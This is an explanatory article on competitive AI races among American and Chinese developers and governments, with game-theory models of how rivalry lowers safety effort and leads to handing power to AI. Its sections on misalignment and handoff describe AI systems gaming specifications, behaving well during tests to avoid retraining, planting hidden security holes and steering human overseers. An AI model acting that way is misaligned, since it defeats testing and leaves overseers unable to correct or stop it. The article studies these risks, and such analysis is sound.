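# AI races between companies and states, and how they could hand power to misaligned AI

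## What the race is and what handing power to AI means

An AI race is a competition to build the most capable AI systems, in which being first is valuable enough that each competitor gains by going faster than it would without rivals. The competitors are companies, most of them American or Chinese, and the governments of the United States and China. Critics argue that competition pushes developers to spend less on safety than they otherwise would, and to let AI systems make decisions before anyone can verify what the systems are aiming at. If some of the systems have aims that their developers did not intend, delegating decisions to them could lead to loss of control, meaning that humans can no longer correct or stop an AI system, either temporarily or permanently.

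### Who is competing, and how far apart they are

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, describes the frontier as largely a contest among three American companies: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Meta, Amazon, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI (now SpaceXAI) also train their own models.

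The leading AI companies are weeks apart. The research group Epoch AI combines many capability tests into one index. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on it in November, five points above the previous high. According to Epoch AI, the top score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, so five points is about four months of progress. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra within the month, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) lists the two models together at the top of the index. Google's position shows how fast the order changes. In early September, the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked it seventh among developers, behind two Chinese companies. In October, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 on Epoch's index,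 tying with an Anthropic model about six weeks older.

China's side of the race is more crowded. Gul names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai, Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei among dozens of companies with competitive models, and reports that they compete as hard with one another as with foreign rivals. Even the food-delivery company Meituan has a model, trained entirely on Chinese chips. Many Chinese developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

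How far China trails depends on the measure. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached the score of the best open-weight one, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. On December 3, 2026 the answer was 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. On a different index Kimi came even closer: Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted at its launch in October that only one model scored higher. Other measurements give a wider gap:

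- Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, and never by less than four, in an older comparison by Epoch AI.
- In cybersecurity the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, stood six to seven months behind in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Britain's AI Security Institute, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, put the lag for slightly earlier models at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.
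- On tests whose questions are public, open models lagged by four to six months, and on tests whose questions are secret by eight to ten, in the 17-benchmark comparison *How far behind are open models?*

The last result is a reason to treat three months as the low end, since a developer can tune a model, on purpose or by accident, to questions it has already seen. All these figures compare public releases. Companies keep stronger models in-house, and Raschka says they may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The United States has a larger lead in hardware than in scores. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone there, compared with about 10% to China.

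The two governments take part mostly through these companies, by deciding what to fund, buy, permit and forbid. The Associated Press reported in *China closes AI technology gap with the U.S* (2026) that both keep racing to develop more powerful models while voicing concern about the risks. The two countries may have different goals. According to Gul, American companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence, while China cares more about practical uses and about spreading the technology through its economy.

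### Three links from rivalry to loss of control

The argument that a race could hand power to misaligned AI has three links:

1. Rivalry lowers safety effort. Developers test less, or hire fewer safety researchers, than they would without competitors.
2. Rivalry raises delegation. Developers and governments let AI systems do more of the work and make more of the decisions, because waiting for a human costs time.
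3. Some of the systems that receive this power are misaligned, and nobody can tell which.

Each link needs its own evidence. Shortened safety tests support the claim about safety effort, but they don't show that a company has handed power to its models, since it could halve its tests and still have an engineer approve every change the models make. Companies also delegate work to AI for reasons other than competition. Even a monopolist would use a model that writes code for a fraction of an engineer's salary, so a high share of AI-written code does not by itself show that competition caused it. Studies of markets or treaties cannot establish whether the models are misaligned, because that depends on how training works.

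Treating the links separately matters because strong evidence for one can still leave the whole chain unlikely to hold. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the three links has a 50% chance of holding if the earlier ones hold. The chance that all three hold is then one in eight. Conclusive proof of one link, that rivalry lowers safety effort, would raise that chance only to one in four.

The links affect one another. A developer that does less safety work is more likely to produce a misaligned system and less likely to notice it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter, classes race dynamics as a "risk amplifier". It lists the causes of AI risk as misuse, misalignment and the effects of AI on large social systems, and says a race makes all three worse by creating pressure to deploy systems before adequate testing. This classification seems right, because a race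 can be dangerous without creating misaligned systems if it puts them to work sooner and with less checking.

### Misalignment, and why tests cannot rule it out

A misaligned AI pursues aims its developers did not intend. An "aim" here is an outcome that the system's behavior reliably steers toward, whatever happens inside the system. Misuse is a separate problem, in which the system does what its user wants but the user wants to cause harm.

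A model can develop misaligned aims because developers do not specify its aims directly. They train it by adjusting billions of parameters until its outputs score well, and more than one aim can lead to a good score. A model scored on whether its software passes a set of checks may learn to write good software or to get past the checks. Grey and Segerie call the second outcome specification gaming, which means the system satisfies the instructions as stated but defeats their purpose. They also describe a treacherous turn, in which a system appears aligned during training but shows different priorities once it is in use and capable enough to act on them.

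The treacherous turn makes testing hard. Tests record behavior, and a misaligned system has a reason to behave well for as long as bad behavior would lead its developers to retrain it. Suppose that ten of a hundred systems are misaligned and that aligned systems always pass. If half of the misaligned systems fail, 95 systems pass and five of those are misaligned, so the risk that a system is misaligned falls from 10% to about 5% once it passes. If all the misaligned systems can recognize the test and behave well during it, all hundred pass and the risk is still 10%. A test is therefore informative only to the extent that aligned and misaligned systems behave differently during it, and nobody knows how large that difference is for the systems that matter. Researchers can train misaligned models on purpose and check whether a test catches them, but they cannot yet show that models that became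 misaligned by accident would be caught in the same way.

Developers also read the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, and they study its internal computations. Both methods sometimes expose bad behavior, but neither can yet reliably show what a system is aiming at. The result is called unverified alignment, meaning that the system may be aligned but no available test can establish whether it is.

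### Trust handoff and decision handoff

Handing power to such a system can mean two things, which Kokotajlo (2026) distinguishes in *Types of Handoff to AIs*, a draft from the forecasting group AI Futures Project. A trust handoff puts AI systems in a position where they could seize power or do grave harm if they chose to. A decision handoff lets AI systems make the important decisions in practice, even if a human formally approves them. A person can give up the ability to stop an AI without giving up the decisions, and the reverse is at least conceivable.

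Kokotajlo's small example of a trust handoff is a programmer who had an AI write most of a codebase. The AI could have planted security holes that the programmer would never notice, and the programmer assumes that it didn't. His large example comes from *AI 2027*, the group's fictional scenario, in which a company runs thousands of copies of a model named Agent-4 across its data centers. The company has the copies help manage the security of their own network and gives them the job of designing and aligning their successor. This is called recursive self-improvement, which means that AI systems design and train their own successors with little or no human work. Agent-4 appears obedient, but if it isn't, the company no longer has any way to stop it.

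In the small case of the decision handoff, the same programmer, some time later, states only the general goal and accepts nearly every suggestion with a keystroke. In the large case, set in July 2028, an American AI system negotiates a treaty with its Chinese counterpart while a human oversight committee watches. The committee could object, but it approves because it has learned that whenever it objects, the system patiently explains why the committee is wrong. Kokotajlo compares this to a kingdom with a child on the throne and a trusted vizier. The child's word is law, but to predict whether the kingdom will go to war, one should study the vizier.

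Large decision handoffs will usually come after trust handoffs, because it is hard to picture an AI steering a society while guards could still reliably stop it. The gap may be long, and the two handoffs require different assurances. A board might be certain that a candidate for chief executive will never lie or refuse to be fired, and still reject the candidate because their priorities are wrong. Kokotajlo expects most people in charge of AI programs to hand off trust too early, while the risk is high, and decisions too late, after human approval has become a formality that slows things down.

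One reader of the draft objected that "trust handoff" is too slippery a term to use. The reader argued that it is a matter of degree, though people speak of it as an event with a date, and that probably no one will ever make a decision that feels like handing off trust. If one person wants never to do it and another thinks it inevitable, they may not even disagree, because a system of many AIs watching one another could be called either a way to avoid the handoff or an extreme form of it. The reader added that a company's employees could destroy the company if they all chose to, yet nobody says the shareholders have handed off trust. The reader thought it better to ask how much oversight there is, how good the checks are, and how far power is concentrated in one AI.

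Kokotajlo concedes much of this, agreeing that both handoffs are matters of degree and that treating them as yes-or-no is a convenience. The objection seriously weakens forecasts that give a month for the trust handoff, since two careful people could watch the same events and date it a year apart. It weakens the distinction itself less, because evaluators can investigate whether a particular model could do serious damage without detection. Another commenter quotes Anthropic doing so for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, which the company judged "likely unable to conduct significant subtle sabotage" without the sabotage often becoming obvious. That judgment is about what the model can do, so it holds even if the model's aims are bad, but it stops applying as models improve.

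### Four ideas from game theory

Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Four of its ideas recur in arguments about AI races. In the tables below, each cell gives the payoff to the developer on the left, then to the developer along the top. The numbers are invented, and only their order and rough size matter.

A **Nash equilibrium** is a combination of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. Suppose a leading developer and a follower could each help pay for a shared set of safety tests. The tests cost 3, split evenly if both pay. They are worth 5 to the leader, whose models are riskier, and 2 to the follower.

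| | Follower pays | Follower does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pays** | 3.5, 0.5 | 2, 2 |
| **Leader does not** | 5, −1 | 0, 0 |

A cell is an equilibrium if neither side would gain by switching its choice alone. Only the top right cell qualifies. The leader's payoff would fall from 2 to 0 if it refused to contribute, and the follower's would fall from 2 to 0.5 if it contributed. An equilibrium is a prediction of where choices will settle, and the result may be neither fair nor good.

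An **externality** is a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than whoever makes the choice. The important one here is the shared hazard, the risk of a catastrophe that harms every competitor, no matter who causes it. Suppose that skipping a round of tests saves one of two developers 3 units but adds a risk of catastrophe that costs each of them 2 units.

| | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
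| **A tests** | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |
| **A skips** | 1, −2 | −1, −1 |

A developer skips whenever the saving, *s*, is larger than its own share of the harm, *h*. With *n* developers the total harm is *n* × *h*, so if the saving is between *h* and *n* × *h*, they all skip and are collectively worse off. If *h* is 2, that range is 2 to 4 with two developers and 2 to 20 with ten, which is one reason the number of competitors matters. The table does not include the public, which also bears the hazard.

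Even without a catastrophe, the table above is a **prisoner's dilemma**, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had defected. Each developer chooses between racing (developing at full speed) and pacing (holding capability back so that safety work can keep up). They compete for a market worth 8, and racing costs 2. If only one developer races, it takes the whole market; otherwise they split it.

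| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 4, 4 | 0, 6 |
| **A races** | 6, 0 | 2, 2 |

A competitor that races gets 6 instead of 4 if its rival paces, and 2 instead of 0 if its rival races. So both race, and each gets 2 when it could have had 4 if both had paced. Promising to pace does not help, because each would gain 2 by breaking the promise. A rule that limits all competitors at once does help, if the penalty for breaking it is larger than 2.

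In a **stag hunt**, each side does best by cooperating if the other cooperates, but may not cooperate because it doubts the other will. The name comes from Rousseau's story in which hunters can catch a stag only together, while any one of them can leave to catch a hare. The market game becomes a stag hunt if we add a shared hazard that lowers each developer's payoff by 3 as soon as anyone races.

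| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 4, 4 | −3, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, −3 | −1, −1 |

There are now two equilibria, one in which both pace and one in which both race. If *p* is the chance that the rival paces, pacing yields 7*p* − 3 on average and racing yields 4*p* − 1, so pacing is better only when *p* is above two thirds. Good evidence that the rival is pacing would be enough to make pacing the better choice, without any penalty.

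The two games differ only in the size of the hazard, and the dilemma becomes a stag hunt when the hazard exceeds 2. Real developers disagree about how large the hazard is. If A puts it at 1, A races whatever B does. B may put it at 3 and much prefer that both pace, but once B expects A to race, it loses 1 by racing and 3 by pacing, so it races too.

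## Models in which each developer chooses its safety level once

In the tables above, a developer either tests or skips, and either races or paces, but real developers choose how much safety work to do. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how that amount depends on the number of rivals, their strength, and how much a developer would mind losing to them. Several later models extend this one.

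These models cover only the first link, from rivalry to lower safety effort. A "disaster" in them is an event that becomes more likely when safety falls, and the mathematics is the same whether or not misaligned AI causes it. A reader in *AI arms race*, a LessWrong forum discussion of the model, pointed out that "AI" could just as well stand for an imaginary superweapon.

### The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model

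In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, which is a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

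µ sets how much capability counts compared with risk-taking. If µ is 10, a team that drops every precaution gains only a tenth of the gap between the weakest and strongest possible teams. If µ is 0.5, the weakest possible team can beat the strongest by dropping its precautions while the stronger team keeps its own.

A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team does not care who wins if *e* = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* = 1.

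Suppose first that no team knows any capability, including its own. All teams are then in the same position, so in equilibrium they choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Now let one team lower its safety by a small amount, ε. This has two effects:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth *s* to it and losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, a difference of *es*, so it gains ε*es*/µ.
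- In the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway, its AI is now more dangerous by ε. It loses ε/*n*.

In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so *es*/µ = 1/*n*, which gives

*s* = µ/(*en*),

or full safety if µ is at least *en*. The number of teams matters because a team with many rivals seldom wins, and so it seldom suffers from its own recklessness, while the gain from cutting a corner stays the same.

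With five teams, *e* = 1 and µ = 2, a team that cuts its safety by ε when all are at full safety gains 0.5ε and loses 0.2ε, so every team cuts. As safety falls, winning is more likely to end in disaster, so the gain from a further cut shrinks. The teams stop at *s* = 0.4, where the gain and loss are both 0.2ε and the risk of disaster is 60%. With only two teams, the gain and loss already balance at full safety, and the risk is zero. Lower enmity also reduces the risk, since five teams with *e* = 0.5 choose *s* = 0.8, which leaves a 20% risk.

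### What the teams know

Armstrong and colleagues then let each team learn its own capability, *x*, but not the other teams'. Weighing gain against loss in the same way, each team chooses a safety level of *x*/*k*, where *k* = *e*(*n* − 1) + 1. With two teams, *e* = 1 and µ = 2, each team chooses *s* = *x*/2, and the more capable team always wins. The higher of two capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 2 averages 1.33, so the winner's safety level averages 0.67 and the risk of disaster is 33%.

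The same two teams were perfectly safe when they knew nothing. They are less safe now because stronger teams trade part of their advantage for safety, which brings the scores closer together. In this example the scores spread over a range of 1 instead of 2, so a team that cuts safety by a given amount is twice as likely to overtake its rival.

With public information, every team knows the others' capabilities, and the leader's safety level depends on its lead over the second team, Δ. For example, if *e* is 0.5 and the lead is 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. The second team could then win only by choosing a level below 0.2. Winning would be worth less than 0.2 to it, while losing is worth half of 0.4, or 0.2, so it has no reason to undercut the leader. If the leader chose a higher level, the second team would overtake it. In general, the leader chooses Δ/*e*, or full safety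 if its lead is at least *e*.

| What teams know | Winner's safety (at most 1) | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | µ/(*en*) | 1 − µ/(*en*), or 0 if µ ≥ *en* |
| Their own capability | *x*/*k* | 1 − *n*µ/((*n* + 1)*k*), or *k*ⁿ/((*n* + 1)µⁿ) if µ ≥ *k* |
| Everyone's capability | Δ/*e* | 1 − µ/(*e*(*n* + 1)), plus (µ − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/(*e*(*n* + 1)µⁿ) if µ ≥ *e* |

Some values show how these formulas behave:

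| Teams | Enmity | µ | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |

Ignorance is always safest in this model, a result Armstrong and colleagues call surprising. Whether public information is worse than private depends on the parameters. With two teams, *e* = 0.5 and µ = 1, public information is safer. A team that knows only its own capability would need an *x* of 1.5 to take full precautions, which no team can have. If capabilities are public, the leader takes full precautions whenever it is ahead by 0.5 or more, which happens in a quarter of races. When capability matters much more than risk-taking, private information is far safer. For two teams with *e* = 1 and µ = 10, the risk is about 1% with private information and 10% with public, because two strong teams can still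 happen to be close in capability.

Armstrong and colleagues defended the no-information case by arguing that in 2013 people knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. That defense is much weaker now, because developers can compare their rivals' released models, though not their in-house ones, which puts them between the private and public cases. In the public case, a developer with a small lead chooses little safety, which is a reason to worry when the leaders are only weeks apart. But nobody can measure µ or *e* for real companies, and the model cannot convert a lead in weeks into a probability of disaster.

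### How the number of competitors changes the risk

With public information, *e* = 1 and µ = 2, the risk of disaster is 0.42 for two teams, 0.53 for three, 0.61 for four and 0.67 for five. Each additional team raises the risk by less than the one before. The risk rises because the average lead shrinks when more teams share the same range of capabilities. With *n* teams, the average lead is µ/(*n* + 1), which is a third of the range for two teams and a sixth for five.

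However, more teams can make the race safer when information is private and µ is large, because only weak teams then take risks, and the best of many teams is seldom weak. At *e* = 0.5 and µ = 6, the risk is 2.1% with two teams and 0.5% with five. Armstrong and colleagues still thought merging teams was the more useful policy, since splitting them up would help only in very specific situations.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, reaches a similar result from a different starting point. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models the period between AI that can automate the engineering of machine learning and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company fixes at the start the share of its computing power that goes to capability research. Faster research improves its chance of winning a commercial prize but leaves less time to accumulate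 safety knowledge.

| Companies | Share of computing power for research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 53% |
| 3 | 50% | 75% |
| 4 or 5 | 95% | 81% |

The 75% is an input that Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan then tuned the strength of the contest until three companies would choose to use half their computing power for research. The model's contribution is to show how the outcome changes when a company enters or leaves. Going from three companies to two helps much more than going from five to three, partly because with four or more, the companies already put everything they can into research.

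The two models differ in what a new competitor adds. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, it adds another random draw of capability. In Gan's, each new company brings its own computing power, but the danger is scaled so that having more companies raises it only if they also go faster. When Gan drops that scaling and lets each company bring its own danger, companies may respond to a new rival by slowing down, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, from one company to five. The models' agreement is some evidence that more competitors mean more risk, though both assume that safety and speed compete.

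### Racing at a loss

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, models that competition explicitly. Firms race to build artificial general intelligence, and each divides limited resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed raises a firm's chance of finishing first, while putting more into safety delays the firm but lowers the risk of "doom", a catastrophe that harms everyone.

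Their first result is that when a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, the industry as a whole shifts toward speed, and AGI, when it arrives, is more likely to bring doom. The split alone causes this, since no money or chips are added.

Their second result is that firms keep racing even when there are so many of them, and doom is so likely, that a firm can expect to lose by reaching AGI. Below a critical number of firms, it can expect to gain. Dziuda explained why they keep racing to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita teach. If other firms are racing, a catastrophe will hit a firm whether or not it takes part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

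Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Let AGI be worth 10 to the winner if it goes well, and let doom be worth −20 to every firm. A single firm working slowly faces a 20% chance of doom, so it can expect 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4, and it goes ahead. With five firms racing, the chance of doom is 45%, and even the winner can expect only 0.55 × 10 − 0.45 × 20 = −3.5. If one of the five left, the chance of doom would fall to 42%, and that firm could expect −0.42 × 20 = −8.4. If it stays, it has a one-in-five chance of winning and can expect 0.55 × 10 / 5 − 0.45 × 20 = −7.9. So it stays, as do the other four, although all five would rather that nobody built AGI.

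Bueno de Mesquita suggests that this helps explain why some heads of AI companies call for regulation while investing billions in the race, since a rule that binds everyone would relieve the pressure on each of them. The behavior fits the model, but a company might also act this way because it believes it is more careful than its rivals or expects to cope better with regulation. The behavior is therefore weak evidence that the companies are racing at a loss.

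In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it makes AGI safer on arrival when there are few firms and more dangerous when there are many. Firms in a concentrated industry use part of any added resources for safety, so limiting their computing power could delay AGI but also make it more dangerous when it came. Dziuda prefers to limit the number of competitors and then support the ones that remain. However, a regulator would have to know whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. That depends on how likely doom is, and developers disagree about this.

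Other policies look better in the model. If a firm can convincingly commit to moving slowly, its competitors should slow down too, and a cautious public project could have the same effect.

### One winner and one disaster

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to a race between two states, so that a lead improves a state's odds but does not guarantee victory. They call a race decisive if a small lead makes victory much more likely, and they find that decisive races are usually more dangerous. They also find that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive, because states that discover a wide gap between them compete less. Armstrong and colleagues' warning that information increases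 danger therefore depends partly on their assumption that the best team is certain to win.

In Gan's model, too, the leader is not certain to win. A year's head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 2.5, which gives it a 55% chance of winning against two rivals that are both a year behind. Making the head start half as decisive lowers the model's chance of catastrophe from 75% to 49%. The order of the leading developers has changed within months, which suggests that being first has not been decisive so far. It may become decisive if a leader's AI begins to design its successors and the lead becomes self-reinforcing.

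Sharing the prize reduces the danger in a similar way. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the Armstrong model a pledge by every firm to give away part of any enormous profits. Suppose the winner gives away half, and each firm values that half at 60% of what it would be worth as the firm's own money. A losing firm then gets some benefit instead of nothing, which affects safety choices in the same way as lowering enmity from 1 to 0.625. With two teams, µ = 2 and public information, the risk of disaster falls from 0.42 to 0.28. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that the winner might by then be powerful enough to ignore the pledge.

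In the original model, only the winner can cause a disaster. This is too optimistic if several developers reach dangerous capabilities within weeks of one another. If five developers each deploy a system with a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and the failures are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 41%, compared with 10% under the model. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the race becomes more dangerous as the loser's safety matters more relative to the winner's. Each side's own precautions slow it down, while part of its protection depends on the other side.

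Competing for the prize is also more dangerous when the companies share the harm from a disaster. In Gan's model with three companies, each bears only a third of the danger it creates and competes for the prize. Together, these two pressures lead the companies to use 50% of their computing power for research. They would use 0.33% if speed did not affect the prize, and 3.1% if they competed for it but each counted all the danger from its own research.

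The assumption that a disaster is final has the opposite effect. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies two firms that can either release a product early or test it first. If a released product proves unsafe, the firm pays for part of the harm and withdraws it. Competition can then cause a rushed release, but it can also cause too little early release, because each firm would rather wait and learn from the other's mistakes. This model seems to fit chatbots that give bad medical advice, but it does not apply to loss of control, when nobody can withdraw the system.

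### Safety work that also improves the product

In the Armstrong model, each unit of safety reduces speed by one unit. One objection is that some safety work pays for itself, because customers want AI that follows instructions and doesn't break things. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite an earlier model, by Stafford and colleagues, in which safety and research progress complement each other.

If safety slows a team only half as much as before because it also improves the product, the effect in the Armstrong model is the same as doubling µ. For five teams with *e* = 1 and µ = 2, the risk of disaster falls from 0.60 to 0.20 with no information, from 0.67 to 0.33 with private information, and from 0.67 to 0.45 with public information. If safety did not slow teams at all, every team would choose full safety.

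The reply is weaker if only some kinds of safety work have commercial value. Suppose the first 0.3 of safety doesn't slow a team down and the rest slows it as much as before. Five teams with no information would still choose 0.4, as they did when all safety work slowed them, because they were already doing the first 0.3. Their choice would change only if the part that doesn't slow them exceeded 0.4. This version seems closer to the truth. Customers notice when a model ignores their instructions, but they cannot see whether a company spent another month looking for hidden aims in a model that behaves well. That search has little commercial value, but it is the work that matters when a misaligned system passes its tests.

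The same distinction matters for the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. Spending that increases both speed and safety would weaken the trade-off between them, but a firm would still have to choose how much to spend on safety measures that don't speed up development.

Cheaper or better safety work can also encourage companies to go faster. In Gan's model, raising the productivity of safety research by a quarter would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if no company changed speed. But the three companies respond by raising the share of computing power they use for research from 50% to 61%, so the risk falls only to 66%. That is about three quarters of the reduction they would have had without speeding up.

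### Choosing only once

In the Armstrong model, each team sets its safety level once and keeps it until the race ends. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams could reach the same result gradually, each cutting safety a little in response to the others' cuts. Another reader on LessWrong doubted this, arguing that a lab's investment in safety may change radically over time, and may rise a lot if its leaders come to believe their current work could end in catastrophe. For the same reason, the reader doubted that teams become more dangerous when they learn their own capability, since a lab that discovers how close it is may become more careful. When Armstrong and colleagues published the model in *AI & Society* in 2016, they said its lessons depended on whether the results would "persist in more realistic models".

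When each team chooses its safety level only once, restraint also can't bring any reward. In the Armstrong model, extra precautions only slow a team down, because no rival can see them and take precautions too. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at every moment, from a complete pause to full speed, and openness about capabilities can help them hold back.

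## Models in which rivals watch and answer each other

AI developers watch one another's releases and can change their plans within weeks, so one can slow down on the condition that its rivals do too. Economists model this as a dynamic game, in which players act repeatedly and each choice can depend on what the others have done. In some of these models, self-interested companies hold back without any law or treaty, while in others they race toward a disaster they all foresee. The results differ mainly because the models make different assumptions about how rivals respond when one developer slows down.

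### Racing and pacing against a safety threshold

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, two firms each choose a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed). A firm's capability, *A*, is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research and of society's preparations, rises at a fixed rate *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once either firm is above it, a disaster can strike at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard, or chance of disaster per unit of time, depends on how far the more capable firm is above the threshold.

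Until a disaster happens, firm *i* earns profit at the rate

exp(α*A*ᵢ − β*A*ⱼ),

where *A*ᵢ is its own capability and *A*ⱼ is its rival's. A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms profit when both advance. They discount future profits at rate *r*.

Suppose the firms are level and exactly at the threshold. If both pace, they move along the threshold at speed *g*, and their profits grow at *g*(α − β) without any risk. If both race, their profits grow at α − β, but a disaster may end them. Racing therefore adds (1 − *g*)(α − β) to the growth of profits, and the hazard works against it like an extra discount rate. Joint pacing is worth at least as much as joint racing when

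effective hazard ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β).

The effective hazard is the constant hazard that would make racing as valuable as it is under the true hazard, which may rise as the firms move further past the threshold.

If α = 2, β = 1, *r* = 3 and *g* = ½, and the hazard is 0.9 everywhere above the threshold, the right-hand side is 0.5, so pacing is better. Per unit of starting profit, pacing is worth 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.40 to each firm, and racing is worth 1/(3 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.345.

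The firms may still race. Suppose one firm is just ahead of a rival that races no matter what. By dropping to speed *g*, the leader can stay on the threshold and avoid the hazard for a while, but its profit then grows more slowly by (1 − *g*)α, which is 1.0 here. It gets nothing back from its rival, which has not slowed down. Avoiding a hazard of 0.9 is not worth a loss of 1.0, so the best reply to racing is to race. These two cutoffs separate three regimes:

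| Effective hazard | In the example | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Only racing |
| Between the cutoffs | 0.5 to 1.0 | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Above 1.0 | Only pacing |

The middle regime is a stag hunt, because each firm wants to pace if the other will. In the top regime, a firm that is slightly ahead gains by pacing for a while even if its rival never slows down. Faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs. At *g* = 0.8 the cutoffs are 0.2 and 0.4, and a hazard of 0.9 would rule out permanent racing.

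In the pacing equilibrium, the leader has to hold back more than the follower, because it waits while the follower races to draw level. Only then do both pace. Even in the top regime, firms that start too far above the threshold keep racing, because a pause long enough for safety to catch up would sacrifice too much growth and still expose them to the hazard. In the example, two level firms pause only if they are at most about 0.06 above the threshold. Racing firms cover that distance in about an eighth of a unit of time, so restraint has to begin early.

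This model's most generous assumption is that both firms can see where the threshold is. Real developers cannot, because alignment is unverified, and disagreement about the threshold could be enough to start a race. The model also takes safety progress as given, so neither firm can speed it up by spending more on research.

### How hidden capabilities weaken pacing

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* adds a lag, *L*, between developing a capability and deploying it, to represent the stronger models that companies keep in-house. Only deployed models earn profits or create risk, and a firm cannot see what its rival has developed but not yet deployed.

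Because of the lag, either firm can cheat by racing in secret for *L* units of time while its rival keeps to the slower speed *g*. This builds a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*. When the rival finds out, it races too, but it cannot close the gap because both firms are then moving at full speed. The threat of retaliation deters cheating only if the lead is too small to be worth the danger of both firms racing.

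In the example with a hazard of 0.9, pacing can last with a lag of up to about 0.61 units of time. With a hazard of 0.6, the limit is only 0.09. Both hazards are in the middle regime, but at 0.6 pacing is only slightly better than racing, so even a small secret lead can make racing the better choice. If the effective hazard is at or above the upper cutoff, pacing can last with any lag. Joint racing remains a possible outcome at every lag.

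This gives companies a selfish reason to let outsiders see their unreleased models. Fudenberg and Koh suggest evaluators who work inside the company, such as staff from METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan's paper on restraint between two countries, involves the same temptation to advance secretly for a later benefit. In the paper, monitoring that detects secret advances quickly keeps this temptation in check.

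### One company's restraint and a common rule

Gan measures the difference between racing and pacing in months and percentages. The companies in the model fix their research shares at the start, but Gan also calculates how the others would respond if one company committed to going slowly. A "common rule" here means the single research share that would be best for the companies as a group if they all had to follow it.

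| Three companies | Share of computing power for research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| One company at 0.06%, the others respond | 35% for the others | | 57% |

Delay helps in this model because safety knowledge accumulates with time, and knowledge gained early lowers the danger at every later level of capability. But delay also exposes the world for longer to the models that already exist. A racing company accepts another month of delay only if it cuts the cumulative hazard by 0.083, while under a common rule a cut of 0.0025 is enough. The racing company requires about 33 times as much because it bears only part of the danger and because delaying alone lowers its chance of winning the prize. A common rule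 delays everyone equally, so nobody's chance of winning changes.

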